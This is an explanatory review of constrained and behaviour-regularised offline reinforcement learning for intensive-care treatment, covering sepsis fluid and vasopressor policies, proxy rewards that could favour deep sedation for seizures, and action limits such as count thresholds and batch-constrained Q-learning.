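# Constrained and behaviour-regularised reinforcement learning for intensive-care treatment

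## How treatment policies are learned from intensive-care records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making a series of decisions, where each decision changes the situation for the next. Intensive-care researchers apply it to hospital records to learn a treatment policy, which is a rule that recommends a drug dose or machine setting every hour or every few hours, based on the patient's current condition. Constrained and behaviour-regularised reinforcement learning restrict the policy, for example by capping doses or penalising departures from what clinicians did. Researchers add these restrictions because an unrestricted policy can score highly for recommending treatment that hardly any clinician would give.

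### A hospital stay as a series of decisions

In studies of sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail, researchers divide each patient's stay into steps of equal length, usually four hours and sometimes one. The *state* is a summary of the patient at a given step, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs already running. The *action* is the treatment during that step, such as 250 millilitres of intravenous fluid and a low dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. At the next step the patient is in a new state, and the *reward* is a number used to score the change. In many sepsis studies the reward is zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survives and negative if not.

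Seemingly minor choices about how to define states and actions can greatly change the learned policy. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups with similar measurements and used the groups as states. When they repeated the sorting from four other random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. In another experiment, ventilation was the only treatment available, and the policy used it noticeably more often than clinicians did because it had no other way to respond to a patient who needed more care. The overuse disappeared once fluids and vasopressors were also available.

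The algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole stay, counting later ones for a little less. This sum is the *discounted return*:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose survival earns a reward of +100 on the eighteenth four-hour step, after three days. At the first step, that reward is worth about 84 if γ = 0.99 and about 42 if γ = 0.95. Training with the lower value therefore much more strongly favours policies that finish the stay quickly.

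A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that clinicians actually followed, estimated by counting what they did. The *action value*, or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after action a in state s if the policy makes every later decision. As Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out, the best achievable action values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation:

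Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

In words, the value of a dose now equals the reward over the next few hours plus the discounted value of the best dose available in the next state, s′. The E stands for an average over the states that might follow. The equation assumes that the state contains everything from the patient's past that matters for the future, which is a strong assumption when the state is a few dozen measurements.

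Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses the equation to estimate the values iteratively. It starts with arbitrary values. For each recorded step, it computes r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) and moves the stored value of Q(s, a) slightly towards the result. After enough passes through the records, the values settle, and the policy picks the highest-valued action in each state. When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network estimates the values instead.

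### Learning from stored records

A reinforcement learning program can safely learn by trial and error in a video game or simulator, but on a ward this would expose patients to treatments chosen only to see what happens. Medical researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored records alone, and they mostly test the results on stored records too. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested their models in a prospective human trial, two had used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data.

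Much of that data comes from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a series of databases that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston built from the hospital's records. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original MIMIC covered just over 90 patients. MIMIC-III, published in 2015, covered more than 40,000. The current release of MIMIC-IV, described in *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), holds 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. It contains infusions, charted observations, laboratory results, procedures and diagnoses, along with deaths up to one year after the last discharge. The database omits names and shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, but keeps the intervals between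 events intact. Researchers can get access after completing training in human research and signing a data use agreement.

In an earlier release of MIMIC-IV, 11.6% of intensive-care admissions ended in death in hospital, while 38.6% were followed by death within a year. Scoring a policy only on outcomes up to discharge may therefore miss most of the harm.

The databases record ordinary care rather than experiments. Clinicians give more treatment to sicker patients, who die more often, so heavy treatment can look harmful in the records even when it helps. Statisticians call this confounding. If the state leaves out something that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome, the action values will be wrong however many patients the records cover.

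Dividing a patient's stay into time steps can also introduce errors. Frost and colleagues examined cases in MIMIC-IV where a glucose measurement was followed by a change in the patient's insulin infusion dose. When both fell inside the same interval, regular time steps reversed their apparent order in over 70% of cases, so the glucose reading that prompted the change seemed to result from it. Of the 50 studies in their review, 43 had resampled time in a similar way.

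### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) set the pattern for much of the field with *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They took 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III and divided up to 72 hours of data from each into four-hour steps. They described the patient at each step by 48 variables and used a clustering algorithm to sort these descriptions into 750 states.

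Komorowski and colleagues defined each action by the total fluid given in a four-hour step and the highest vasopressor dose in that step. They divided each treatment into five levels, one for no dose and four holding equal shares of the doses clinicians gave, which makes 25 combinations. The top level began at 530 millilitres for fluid and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute for vasopressor. The reward was +100 for survival to 90 days and −100 for death, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

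Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each combination of state and dose led to each next state, and converted the counts into probabilities. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose among treatments clinicians had used with some frequency. They then ran policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, calculates its values, switches every state to its highest-valued dose, and repeats until nothing changes. On average, the final policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. In a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, clinicians gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The researchers put the policy's value at 84.5 and the clinicians' at 56.9, using off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a new policy would have performed.

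In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended their choice of reward by citing trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation had led to worse long-term survival. They added that experienced clinicians warn their juniors against "making the numbers look good". They conceded that four-hour time steps were coarse, and wrote that the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly to patients.

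Other studies reused the AI Clinician's method, often with adjustments. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, in *ICU-Sepsis*, turned it into a public benchmark with the same 25 actions, but required a treatment to appear more than 20 times in a state before they trusted its estimated effects. They also set the discount factor γ to 1 so that only survival counted, not speed. More recent work has moved further from the AI Clinician. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, used MIMIC-IV, hourly steps, and exact doses of four kinds of drug instead of dose bands. They used a neural network to summarise the patient's history, whereas the AI Clinician assigned each patient to one of 750 groups.

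### Two causes of extreme recommendations

A policy may recommend an extreme treatment because it was trained toward the wrong goal, or because it overestimates the benefit of treatments that rarely appear in the records. Both problems can lead to the same recommendation, but they need different fixes.

Policies tend to be given the wrong goal because survival is hard to learn from. It gives one number per patient, at the end of the stay, so it is hard to tell which of eighteen decisions deserves the credit. Researchers therefore often use a proxy reward, a stand-in for the outcome people care about that can be measured at every step, such as a pain score or a score of organ failure. Riachi and colleagues describe a way to add such signals without changing the goal. The reward at each step gains the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ can be any score of the patient's state, such as an estimated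 risk of death. Over a whole stay the added terms cancel, leaving only a starting value that no treatment can alter, so the best policy remains the same. Riachi and colleagues note that the intermediate rewards in several sepsis studies did not have this form, so those policies were trained towards a somewhat different goal from survival.

When the proxy conflicts with the real outcome, the policy optimises the proxy. One harmful example, discussed in the next section, is deep sedation that suppresses a patient's seizures. Riachi and colleagues describe a hypothetical policy that also decides which tests to order and loses reward for bad results. It might stop ordering blood tests for a patient whose infection is getting worse. In both cases the harmful choice earns the most reward, so perfectly estimated action values would only make the policy choose it more reliably.

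Romero-Hernández and Camara tested the effect of the goal fairly directly. From 47,144 stays they trained one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and death within 30 days of discharge, with death weighted ten times as heavily. They then measured how closely clinicians' doses had matched each policy. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with slightly higher mortality (a correlation of 0.119), and closer agreement with the joint policy with lower mortality (−0.316). The first correlation is weak, and clinicians treat frail patients differently in any case, so these results do not establish that pain-only dosing causes deaths. But the two policies differed in their reward while sharing the same records, the same penalty for departing from clinicians and the same guard against overestimated values.

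In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) coined the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that an algorithm assigns to actions it has not seen in a given state. These values can be too high or too low, but the Bellman equation takes the maximum over actions, so the algorithm favours treatments whose values are too high by accident.

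*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) examined a state from a replication of the AI Clinician in which patients were mostly stable, with a mildly raised white cell count. The most common treatment was 30 millilitres of fluid, barely enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The outcomes below include a simple average, without discounting, of +100 for each survivor and −100 for each death.

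| Treatment | Survived | Died | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common: 30 ml, no vasopressor | 148 | 13 | +83.9 |
| Rare: 848 ml plus vasopressor | 6 | 0 | +100 |

If survival scores +100 and death −100, an aggressive treatment given to only six patients, all of whom survived, has an estimated value of +100. The learned policy therefore prefers it to the common treatment, which has a 92% survival rate and a value of +84. A single death among the six would have lowered the estimate to +66.7 and reversed the choice. Suppose the aggressive treatment's true survival rate is 80%, which gives it a true value of +60. All six patients would still survive 26% of the time. The chance of such an error rises when the policy chooses among many doses. If five rare treatments each have an 80% survival rate and clinicians gave each to six patients, there is a 78% chance that at least one has a perfect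 record, and the policy would choose such a treatment because its estimated value is the highest.

One of the patients in that state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery, and clinicians had already reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The policy would have restarted both, which Ji and colleagues judged likely to raise her risk of fluid in the lungs. The original method's minimum of five occurrences did not prevent this, because there were six.

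That state was not unusual. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which clinicians had most rarely chosen the treatment the policy recommended. On average, the records held 6.4 instances of that treatment per state, compared with 154.5 of the most common one. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87, often at a high dose. The 100 states accounted for about a quarter of all recorded transitions. Komorowski and colleagues had responded to a similar concern in their reply by showing that clinicians chose the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. Both findings can be true, because the problem would be in the remaining third of the states.

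The error also spreads, because an inflated value in one state enters the Bellman equation for every state that leads to it. The policy then starts to make earlier decisions that lead patients towards the overrated treatment. A program that could act would soon try the treatment and correct the estimate after a poor result, but a program learning offline never gets that result. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated hopping robot, training two copies of one algorithm on the same data. The copy that had collected the data learned well, and the copy that only received it did far worse in every trial. The offline learner failed even when given a million steps of expert behaviour, and its value estimates grew without limit as it came to favour actions the expert had never taken.

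Learned policies can also be extreme in recommending too little treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that theirs tended to recommend minimal care for the sickest sepsis patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm assigned a higher value to minimal care, which few such patients had received.

Unlimited records of every dose in every state would eliminate extrapolation error but would not correct a wrong goal. Real records are limited, so learning from them depends on *support*, the combinations of state and treatment that occur often enough in the records to be judged from them.

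Researchers have developed four kinds of restriction to keep policies away from harmful extremes. An action limit removes or clips treatments outside a chosen range, such as doses that clinicians seldom gave. Behaviour regularisation adds a penalty during training that grows as the policy departs from the behaviour policy. Conservative value estimation lowers the estimated values of treatments with little support in the records. A constrained Markov decision process measures harm separately from reward, and maximises reward only among policies whose expected total harm stays below a set limit.

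## Sedation as a shortcut to seizure control

Most seizures in intensive care cause no visible convulsions, so doctors detect them with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Akras, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial intelligence to optimize anti-seizure treatment and EEG-guided decisions*, estimate that 20–30% of critically ill patients on continuous EEG have seizures, and that about 90% of these seizures show no outward signs. The term *epileptiform activity* covers both seizures and related patterns, such as sharp discharges that repeat at regular intervals.

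Software can now label an EEG every few seconds, which makes it easy to calculate a *seizure burden*, the share of time a patient spends with seizure activity. Using this burden as a proxy reward would give a learning algorithm hourly feedback, but it could also reward anaesthetic doses that injure the patient, because such doses can bring the burden to zero.

### Anti-seizure drugs and the harm of deep sedation

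Treatment often starts with a drug such as levetiracetam, which controls seizures without sedating the patient. If seizures persist, doctors often escalate to anaesthetics such as propofol, particularly in status epilepticus, where seizures continue or recur without recovery in between. A common target is *burst suppression*, a state of deep anaesthesia in which the EEG is nearly flat between short bursts of activity. A reward based only on seizure burden would give the same perfect score to a patient in burst suppression and a patient who had recovered.

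Anti-seizure drugs have a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that harmful doses are not far above effective ones. Propofol also lowers blood pressure. Akras and colleagues note that doctors often treat seizures and related patterns aggressively even though the benefit is uncertain.

The evidence that heavy sedation causes harm comes mostly from records of ordinary care. *Effects of Epileptiform Activity on Discharge Outcome in Critically Ill Patients* (Parikh, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) cites one such study, by Marchi and colleagues, of 467 patients with status epilepticus. Patients put into a drug-induced coma had worse outcomes, more infections and longer hospital stays. Critics say such studies are confounded because doctors reserve coma for the sickest patients.

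*The association between the presence and burden of periodic discharges and outcome*, a prospective study of 92 patients with sepsis, shows how hard it is to tell whether discharges, sedation or the illness itself would be the cause of a poor outcome. Of the 23 patients with periodic discharges, 13 were sedated during the EEG, compared with 17 of the 69 without them. The patients with discharges were also sicker, with a median score of 27 against 21 on APACHE II, a measure of acute illness.

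### Whether epileptiform activity itself causes harm

Massachusetts General Hospital describes a study of 1,967 patients in which those with a higher peak burden of epileptiform activity had worse outcomes, in a dose-dependent way. The study did not establish whether suppressing the activity would help. If the activity were only a sign of brain injury, suppressing it would not help, and sedation for that purpose would expose patients to risk without benefit.

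Parikh, Hoffman and colleagues tried to separate the effect of epileptiform activity from that of the drugs. They used records of 995 patients treated at Massachusetts General Hospital between 2011 and 2017. A neural network labelled every two-second stretch of EEG, and the researchers calculated the share labelled epileptiform in each six-hour window during the first 24 hours of recording. They used both the highest share and the average. The outcome was the modified Rankin Scale score at discharge, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). They counted a score of 4 or more, at least moderately severe disability, as a poor outcome.

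They wanted to estimate how each patient would have fared at a given level of activity without drugs. A trial could not ethically withhold treatment, so they compared patients who were similar in 70 characteristics recorded at admission, such as age and diagnosis, and in how strongly their EEG responded to each drug. They estimated the drug response from each patient's doses and EEG.

Very severe activity, filling at least 75% of the worst six-hour window, raised the risk of a poor outcome by 22.2% compared with mild activity. An average burden of 10% or more raised it by 13.52%. Parikh and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. In their sensitivity analysis, the risk was 53–60% with mild activity and 64.5–70.5% with very severe activity. These ranges fit a relative increase better.

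The result depends heavily on the adjustment for drug response. When the researchers matched patients only on their characteristics at admission, the steady rise in risk disappeared, and three more conventional statistical methods did not show it either. This would be expected if drug response distorts the simpler comparisons, but it also means that the finding depends on a simplified pharmacological model in which each drug has the same half-life in every patient and drugs do not interact.

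Parikh and colleagues also simulated a hidden factor that influenced both the activity and the outcome. Very severe activity remained worse than mild activity at every strength of this factor they tried. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the factor strongly raised both the activity and the risk of a poor outcome, as an unrecorded brain injury would.

The study moderately supports treating heavy epileptiform activity and recommends more conservative treatment for patients with a low peak burden. Seizure burden is therefore a reasonable proxy as long as the drugs that reduce it do less damage than the seizures would.

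### Learning doses from disability at discharge

*Safe and Interpretable Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Parikh, Lanners and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same 995 patients, estimates which doses of propofol and levetiracetam would lead to the fewest poor outcomes at discharge. Seizure burden helped determine the dose, but reducing it was not the goal. The four-step method does not use reinforcement learning and needs no hourly reward.

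The first step estimates how each patient responds to each drug. For a single drug, the model is:

Dₜ = e^(−γ) · Dₜ₋₁ + Zₜ

Eₜ = β · (1 − Dₜ^α / (Dₜ^α + ED50^α))

The drug level D is what remains from the previous step plus the new dose Z, and γ sets how fast the body clears the drug. The burden E is β without treatment and falls as D rises. ED50 is the drug level that halves the burden, and α sets how steeply the burden falls around that level.

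The second step summarises each patient's actual treatment as a simple rule, using the hospital's protocol as a template. For propofol, the rule adds one amount to the infusion when activity over the past hour exceeds 25%, another when it exceeds 50%, and so on, with similar terms for the past six and twelve hours. Fitting the rule to the recorded doses shows how aggressively doctors treated that patient.

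The third step finds similar patients. A statistical model predicts the outcome from patients' characteristics and drug responses, and the features that matter most for the prediction get the most weight in judging similarity.

The final step takes a weighted average of the rules that doctors followed for similar patients who did well. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. If doctors gave two such patients 1 and 3 milligrams of propofol per kilogram per hour at the same level of activity, the recommended dose must lie between 1 and 3. The method therefore cannot recommend an extreme dose unless similar patients received one and did well.

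Parikh and colleagues estimated that these regimes would reduce the probability of a poor outcome by an average of 23.6 percentage points (±1.9). The largest reduction, 35.9 points, was for patients whose brains had been short of oxygen, for example after a cardiac arrest.

For mild activity in the past hour, the recommended propofol dose was lower on average than the dose doctors gave, especially for patients with a poor prognosis. For severe activity, it was slightly higher, except in patients with APACHE II scores of 30 or more. The levetiracetam recommendations were close to actual practice in most cases, but for patients with dementia and twelve hours of sustained activity, the recommended dose was 4.2 milligrams per kilogram lower.

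### The simulated comparison

Nobody can observe how a real patient would have fared on a different dose, so the researchers also tested their method on simulated patients. They created 32 scenarios with 1,000 patients each and compared the method with 49 others. These included BCQ, which limits its choices to treatments resembling those in the records, and CQL, which lowers the estimated value of rarely tried treatments. They also tested fixed rules, such as always giving the maximum dose.

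Excluding the versions trained on the simulator's true outcome formula, the matching method did best in 17 of the 32 scenarios and was among the top four in 29. It was never more than 10.1 percentage points behind the best method. It came first in all eight scenarios with long stays and simulated doctors who adjusted doses sensibly. BCQ and CQL did slightly worse in the scenario most like the hospital.

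The comparison favoured the matching method in some respects. The researchers gave it the simulated patients' true drug responses, which it would have to estimate in a hospital. Its template for summarising treatment also used the ten features that determined the simulated doctors' doses. BCQ, CQL and the other deep-learning methods ran for 10,000 training steps on mostly default settings, and more tuning might have improved them.

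Some of the competing methods in the simulation need a reward at every step, and the researchers tried three versions. The crudest proxy rewarded a fall in activity and subtracted a quarter of a point per unit of drug. Another weighed activity and drug dose according to some of the patient's characteristics, and the third was the true outcome formula. Fitted Q-iteration, an older method, did worse the further the reward was from that formula. The choice of reward made little difference to BCQ and CQL when they learned from sensible doctors, though Parikh and colleagues warn that a badly wrong reward could still harm their performance.

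All three rewards penalised drug use, so the experiment did not test training an algorithm on seizure burden alone. The simulator's formulas give a good indication of what would happen. They convert both activity and drug level into harm, and a patient whose average harm exceeds 3 has a poor outcome. The table applies the formulas to a patient with average characteristics, once the drug level has settled.

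| Dose at each step | Epileptiform activity | Harm from activity | Harm from drug | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 32 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 (maximum) | 9 | 0.2 | 22.7 | 22.9 |

The moderate dose leads to a good outcome, and the other two lead to poor ones. An algorithm rewarded only for reducing activity would select the maximum dose, which does more than three times as much harm as no treatment.

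### How far to trust the estimated benefit

The 23.6-point reduction is an estimate from old records, and no patient has received the recommended regimes as part of the study. The estimate depends above all on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, which means that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested and that unmeasured features of the disease might violate it.

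An invented example shows how much a violation could matter. Suppose that propofol has no effect on outcomes, and that ten patients look identical in the records. Five have a mild brain injury and five a severe one, but these injuries are not recorded. Doctors notice that the mildly injured patients are doing well and give them little propofol, and one of the five has a poor outcome. The severely injured patients receive a lot, and four of the five have poor outcomes. Poor outcomes therefore occur in half of all ten patients but only 20% of those on low doses. An analyst who relies on the records would conclude that giving everyone low doses would reduce poor outcomes by 30 percentage points, when the true reduction is zero.

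This bias could produce the finding that patients with mild activity need less propofol, but it would less easily explain why the method recommends slightly more for severe activity.

Doctors also adjust propofol hour by hour for reasons other than the EEG. They may reduce the infusion if a patient's blood pressure drops, and the drop may itself be a sign of a worse outcome. The template contains only recent activity and, for levetiracetam, earlier doses. Parikh and colleagues justify their assumption by arguing that doctors choose regimes based mainly on what they know before treatment, which is doubtful for a drug that doctors can adjust within minutes.

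The method also assumes that doctors' regimes are already close to the best one for each patient. This lets it learn from limited data but restricts what it can discover. If doctors at the hospital sedated every patient of a certain type too deeply, averaging their regimes could not produce a light dose.

The estimate may also be too optimistic because the researchers appear to have chosen the regimes and estimated their benefit on the same patients. This can favour regimes that did well by chance, just as learned policies favour treatments with lucky results. The researchers did set aside other patients, but used them to learn which features mattered for matching.

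The estimated benefit for the sickest patients is so large that it is a reason for caution. The estimated share of poor outcomes falls from 73% to 36% among patients with APACHE II scores of 30 to 34. For this estimate to be correct, adjusting two drugs would have to prevent half of all deaths and serious disabilities in a group of patients who are often dying of something other than seizures.

*Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity* summarises the results of TELSTAR, a randomised trial in patients who had survived a cardiac arrest. Treatment aimed at suppressing epileptiform patterns led to no better outcomes than standard care. This fits poorly with a 35.9-point benefit in a largely similar group, but it is only a partial check on that figure. The trial tested suppression rather than individually tailored doses, some of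 which would be lower than usual. In addition, most patients who die after a cardiac arrest die because doctors withdraw life support, which makes any effect of treatment harder to detect.

The study's most useful contribution is probably its choice of disability or death at discharge as the outcome. Under that measure, a regime that suppressed EEG activity but left patients disabled would have counted as a failure. The size of the benefit will remain uncertain until a trial tests the regimes.

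### An invented patient

There is no well-known published case of a learned policy over-sedating patients to control seizures. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey of the field, cites several epilepsy studies, but these include work on electrical brain stimulation, which does not rely on sedation. The nearest result from intensive-care records is the weak link that Romero-Hernández and Camara found between pain-only dosing and higher mortality. Deep sedation as a shortcut to seizure control is therefore a hypothetical example, although the drugs, the treatment target and the conflict between seizure control and safety are real.

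The patient and all the numbers below are invented. A doctor chooses one of four propofol doses, once. Each dose results in a seizure burden and a level of harm from sedation, both measured in the same arbitrary units. The true score is minus the sum of the two, so a score closer to zero is better. The last column shows how often clinicians choose each dose for patients like this one.

| Propofol dose | Seizure burden | Sedation harm | True score | Clinicians' choice |
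|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | −40 | 20% |
| Low | 20 | 5 | −25 | 50% |
| Medium | 10 | 20 | −30 | 28% |
| High | 0 | 60 | −60 | 2% |

The best choice is the low dose, with a true score of −25. The clinicians' average is:

0.20 × (−40) + 0.50 × (−25) + 0.28 × (−30) + 0.02 × (−60) = −30.1

Suppose the reward is minus the seizure burden. Because there is only one decision, the action value of each dose is its expected reward: −40 for none, −20 for low, −10 for medium and 0 for high. An unrestricted policy picks the high dose. Its true score is −60, about twice as bad as the clinicians' average and worse than giving no propofol.

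The high dose does reduce the seizure burden to zero, so the algorithm has made no estimation error and more records would not change its choice.

Including sedation harm in the reward helps only if its weight is large enough. Suppose the reward is minus the burden minus w times the sedation harm, where w = 1 gives the true score. The policy picks the high dose when w is below 0.25, the medium dose when w is between 0.25 and about 0.67, the low dose from there up to w = 4, and no propofol above that. A designer who gives sedation harm half its true weight would avoid the worst choice, but the policy would still sedate too much because it would pick the medium dose instead of the low one.

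The same patient also illustrates extrapolation error. Suppose the reward is now the true score, and that the high dose causes 100 units of harm in 60% of patients and none in the rest, an average of 60. If a hospital has records of 100 such patients, two would have received the high dose. There is a 16% chance that neither was harmed, in which case the high dose appears to have a perfect score of 0 and the policy recommends it. With 1,000 patients, 20 would have received it, and the chance that it looks better than the low dose falls to about 1 in 3,000 if the estimate for the low dose is accurate.

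## Limiting doses to what clinicians have given

An action limit could rule out the high propofol dose that an unrestricted policy picks for the hypothetical seizure patient, but only if researchers base the limit on similar patients rather than on everyone in the hospital.

### One range for every patient

The simplest limit is a fixed range. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design, trained a policy to set the flow rate for continuous dialysis and clipped the rate to between 0 and 60 millilitres per kilogram per hour. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a policy called GLUCOSE to choose hourly insulin doses and capped them at 10 units. Only 2.29% of recorded doses were higher. Too much insulin can make blood glucose dangerously low, and the researchers wanted a physician to decide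 when a patient might need more.

The recorded doses were capped at 10 units too, so a patient who received 15 units appears in the training data as having received 10. This probably makes 10 units look more effective at lowering glucose than it is.

A fixed cap also doesn't change with the patient's condition. Ten units an hour may suit a patient with a glucose level of 250 milligrams per decilitre but endanger one with a level of 80. In the 10% of internal test cases where GLUCOSE and the clinicians disagreed most, patients' glucose averaged 142. Clinicians gave 5.9 units on average and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8, both far below the cap.

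Researchers can also take the limits from the data. Percentile clipping lowers any dose above a high percentile of recorded doses, say the 99th, to that percentile, and raises any dose below a low percentile to that one. Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, clipped patients' measurements this way, but not their treatments, to reduce the influence of outliers.

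Neither kind of range reliably protects the invented patient. A range covering the whole hospital includes the high dose because some patients with severe seizures received it, so the policy still picks that dose, which has a true score of −60. If 3% of all patients received the high dose, clipping at the 99th percentile would leave it available, while clipping at the 95th would remove it for everyone, including patients with severe seizures who may have needed it.

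When a treatment has several settings, clinicians may never have used a particular combination, even if each setting in it is common. Lee and colleagues studied 10,739 periods of mechanical ventilation. They divided the volume of each breath into seven levels, the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths into four, and the oxygen concentration into seven. Clinicians had used 164 of the 196 possible combinations. Removing the other 32 would still leave 84% of the combinations available for every patient.

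Limiting doses to what clinicians have given would also not stop a policy from using a common setting far too often. One of Lee and colleagues' policies, trained without a penalty for aggressive settings, chose an oxygen concentration of at least 60% in 99% of simulated time steps, compared with 26% for a model trained to imitate clinicians.

### Counting treatments in similar patients

A count threshold adapts the limit to the patient's state. Researchers group similar patients and, for each group, exclude any treatment that clinicians gave fewer than N times. The AI Clinician used a threshold of five, so it allowed the aggressive sepsis treatment that only six patients had received. Choudhary and colleagues compared thresholds of 5 and 20 in otherwise identical models of sepsis care. The table shows how the best possible policy performed in each model.

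| | Recorded patients | Best policy, threshold 5 | Best policy, threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 77% | 96% | 88% |
| Average number of four-hour steps | 13.3 | 24.8 | 11.0 |

A survival rate of 96% would mean preventing more than four-fifths of the recorded deaths by adjusting fluids and vasopressors alone, which is not believable. Choudhary and colleagues suspected that the policy relied on rare treatments that had gone well by chance. When they removed permitted treatments at random, the policy's results varied more at the lower threshold, as would be expected if it relied on a few such treatments.

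The 88% is probably too high as well. A rare treatment with a true survival rate of 80% has a 26% chance of looking better than a common one at 92% if six patients received it, and about a 6% chance if 21 did, the fewest that the higher threshold allows. But with five such treatments, the chance that at least one looks better is still about one in four.

High thresholds leave some states with no permitted treatment. Choudhary and colleagues deleted those states, which is reasonable in a benchmark, but a hospital still has to treat patients who are in them.

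The grouping matters as much as the threshold. If a group mixes mild and severe seizures, high doses for the severe cases count as support for giving high doses to the mild ones.

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) also restricted each state to frequent treatments, but its policy offers the clinician every treatment with an estimated value close to the best. At one threshold for closeness, half of the states had more than one such treatment. In those states, a policy that recommends only the top treatment may be choosing almost arbitrarily.

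A count measures how much evidence exists for a treatment rather than how common it is. If two of 100 patients like the invented one received the high dose, a threshold of 10 removes it, but if 20 of 1,000 did, the same threshold allows it even though the rate is still 2%. More records therefore loosen the limit, although they also reduce extrapolation error. A policy rewarded only for reducing seizures would then return to the high dose.

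A threshold based on the share of similar patients who received a dose avoids this. If a dose must make up at least 5% of clinicians' choices, the high dose, at 2%, remains excluded however large the database grows. The policy's goal has not changed, so it picks the medium dose, the heaviest sedation still allowed. This gives a true score of −30, which is better than −60 and almost the same as the clinicians' average of −30.1, but worse than the low dose's −25.

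### Filtering by what clinicians are likely to do

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) replaces the count with a model of clinicians' behaviour, which estimates how likely they are to choose each treatment in a given state. Fujimoto and colleagues designed the original version for continuous actions, such as exact doses. It draws several candidate actions from the behaviour model, adjusts each slightly, and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

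Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted BCQ to lists of separate actions. A treatment a remains available in state s only if:

G(a | s) / (largest G in state s) > τ

G is the probability from the behaviour model, and τ (tau) is a threshold between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at τ = 1 it imitates the recorded behaviour. Dividing by the largest probability helps when clinicians vary a lot. If they choose evenly among 25 treatments, each has a probability of 4%, so a flat 5% threshold would remove them all. BCQ would keep all 25 unless τ were 1.

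For the invented patient, the low dose is the most common, at 50%. The ratios are 0.40 for no propofol, 1 for low, 0.56 for medium and 0.04 for high. If the reward is seizure burden, the policy chooses the medium dose at any threshold from 0.04 up to 0.56. Above 0.56, only the low dose remains. That is the right choice, but the policy makes it by copying the most common treatment, regardless of the reward.

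BCQ's success on video games also owed much to imitation. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues trained it on 10 million recorded steps from a partly trained game-playing program. It outperformed all the other offline algorithms they tested and played at least as well as the program did when the program made no random moves. They compared its learning to a robust form of imitation.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, applied BCQ to 18,377 intensive-care stays. They estimated how likely clinicians were to choose each treatment, using either a neural network or a lookup of the most similar recorded states. The learned policy had a lower estimated value than the clinicians' policy in 12 of 32 comparisons when BCQ used the neural network, and in 7 of 32 when it used the lookup. The evaluation also used the lookup method, which may explain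 part of the difference.

Even with the filter, the policies' overall pattern of treatment differed substantially from the clinicians'. BCQ restricts which treatments a policy may choose but not how often, so a dose that clinicians give to a quarter of similar patients can become the policy's choice for all of them.

### Limits during training and limits afterwards

Researchers can apply a limit to a finished policy or build it into the Bellman update, the step that calculates action values during training. BCQ builds it into the update by taking the maximum only over treatments that pass the filter when it calculates the value of the next state.

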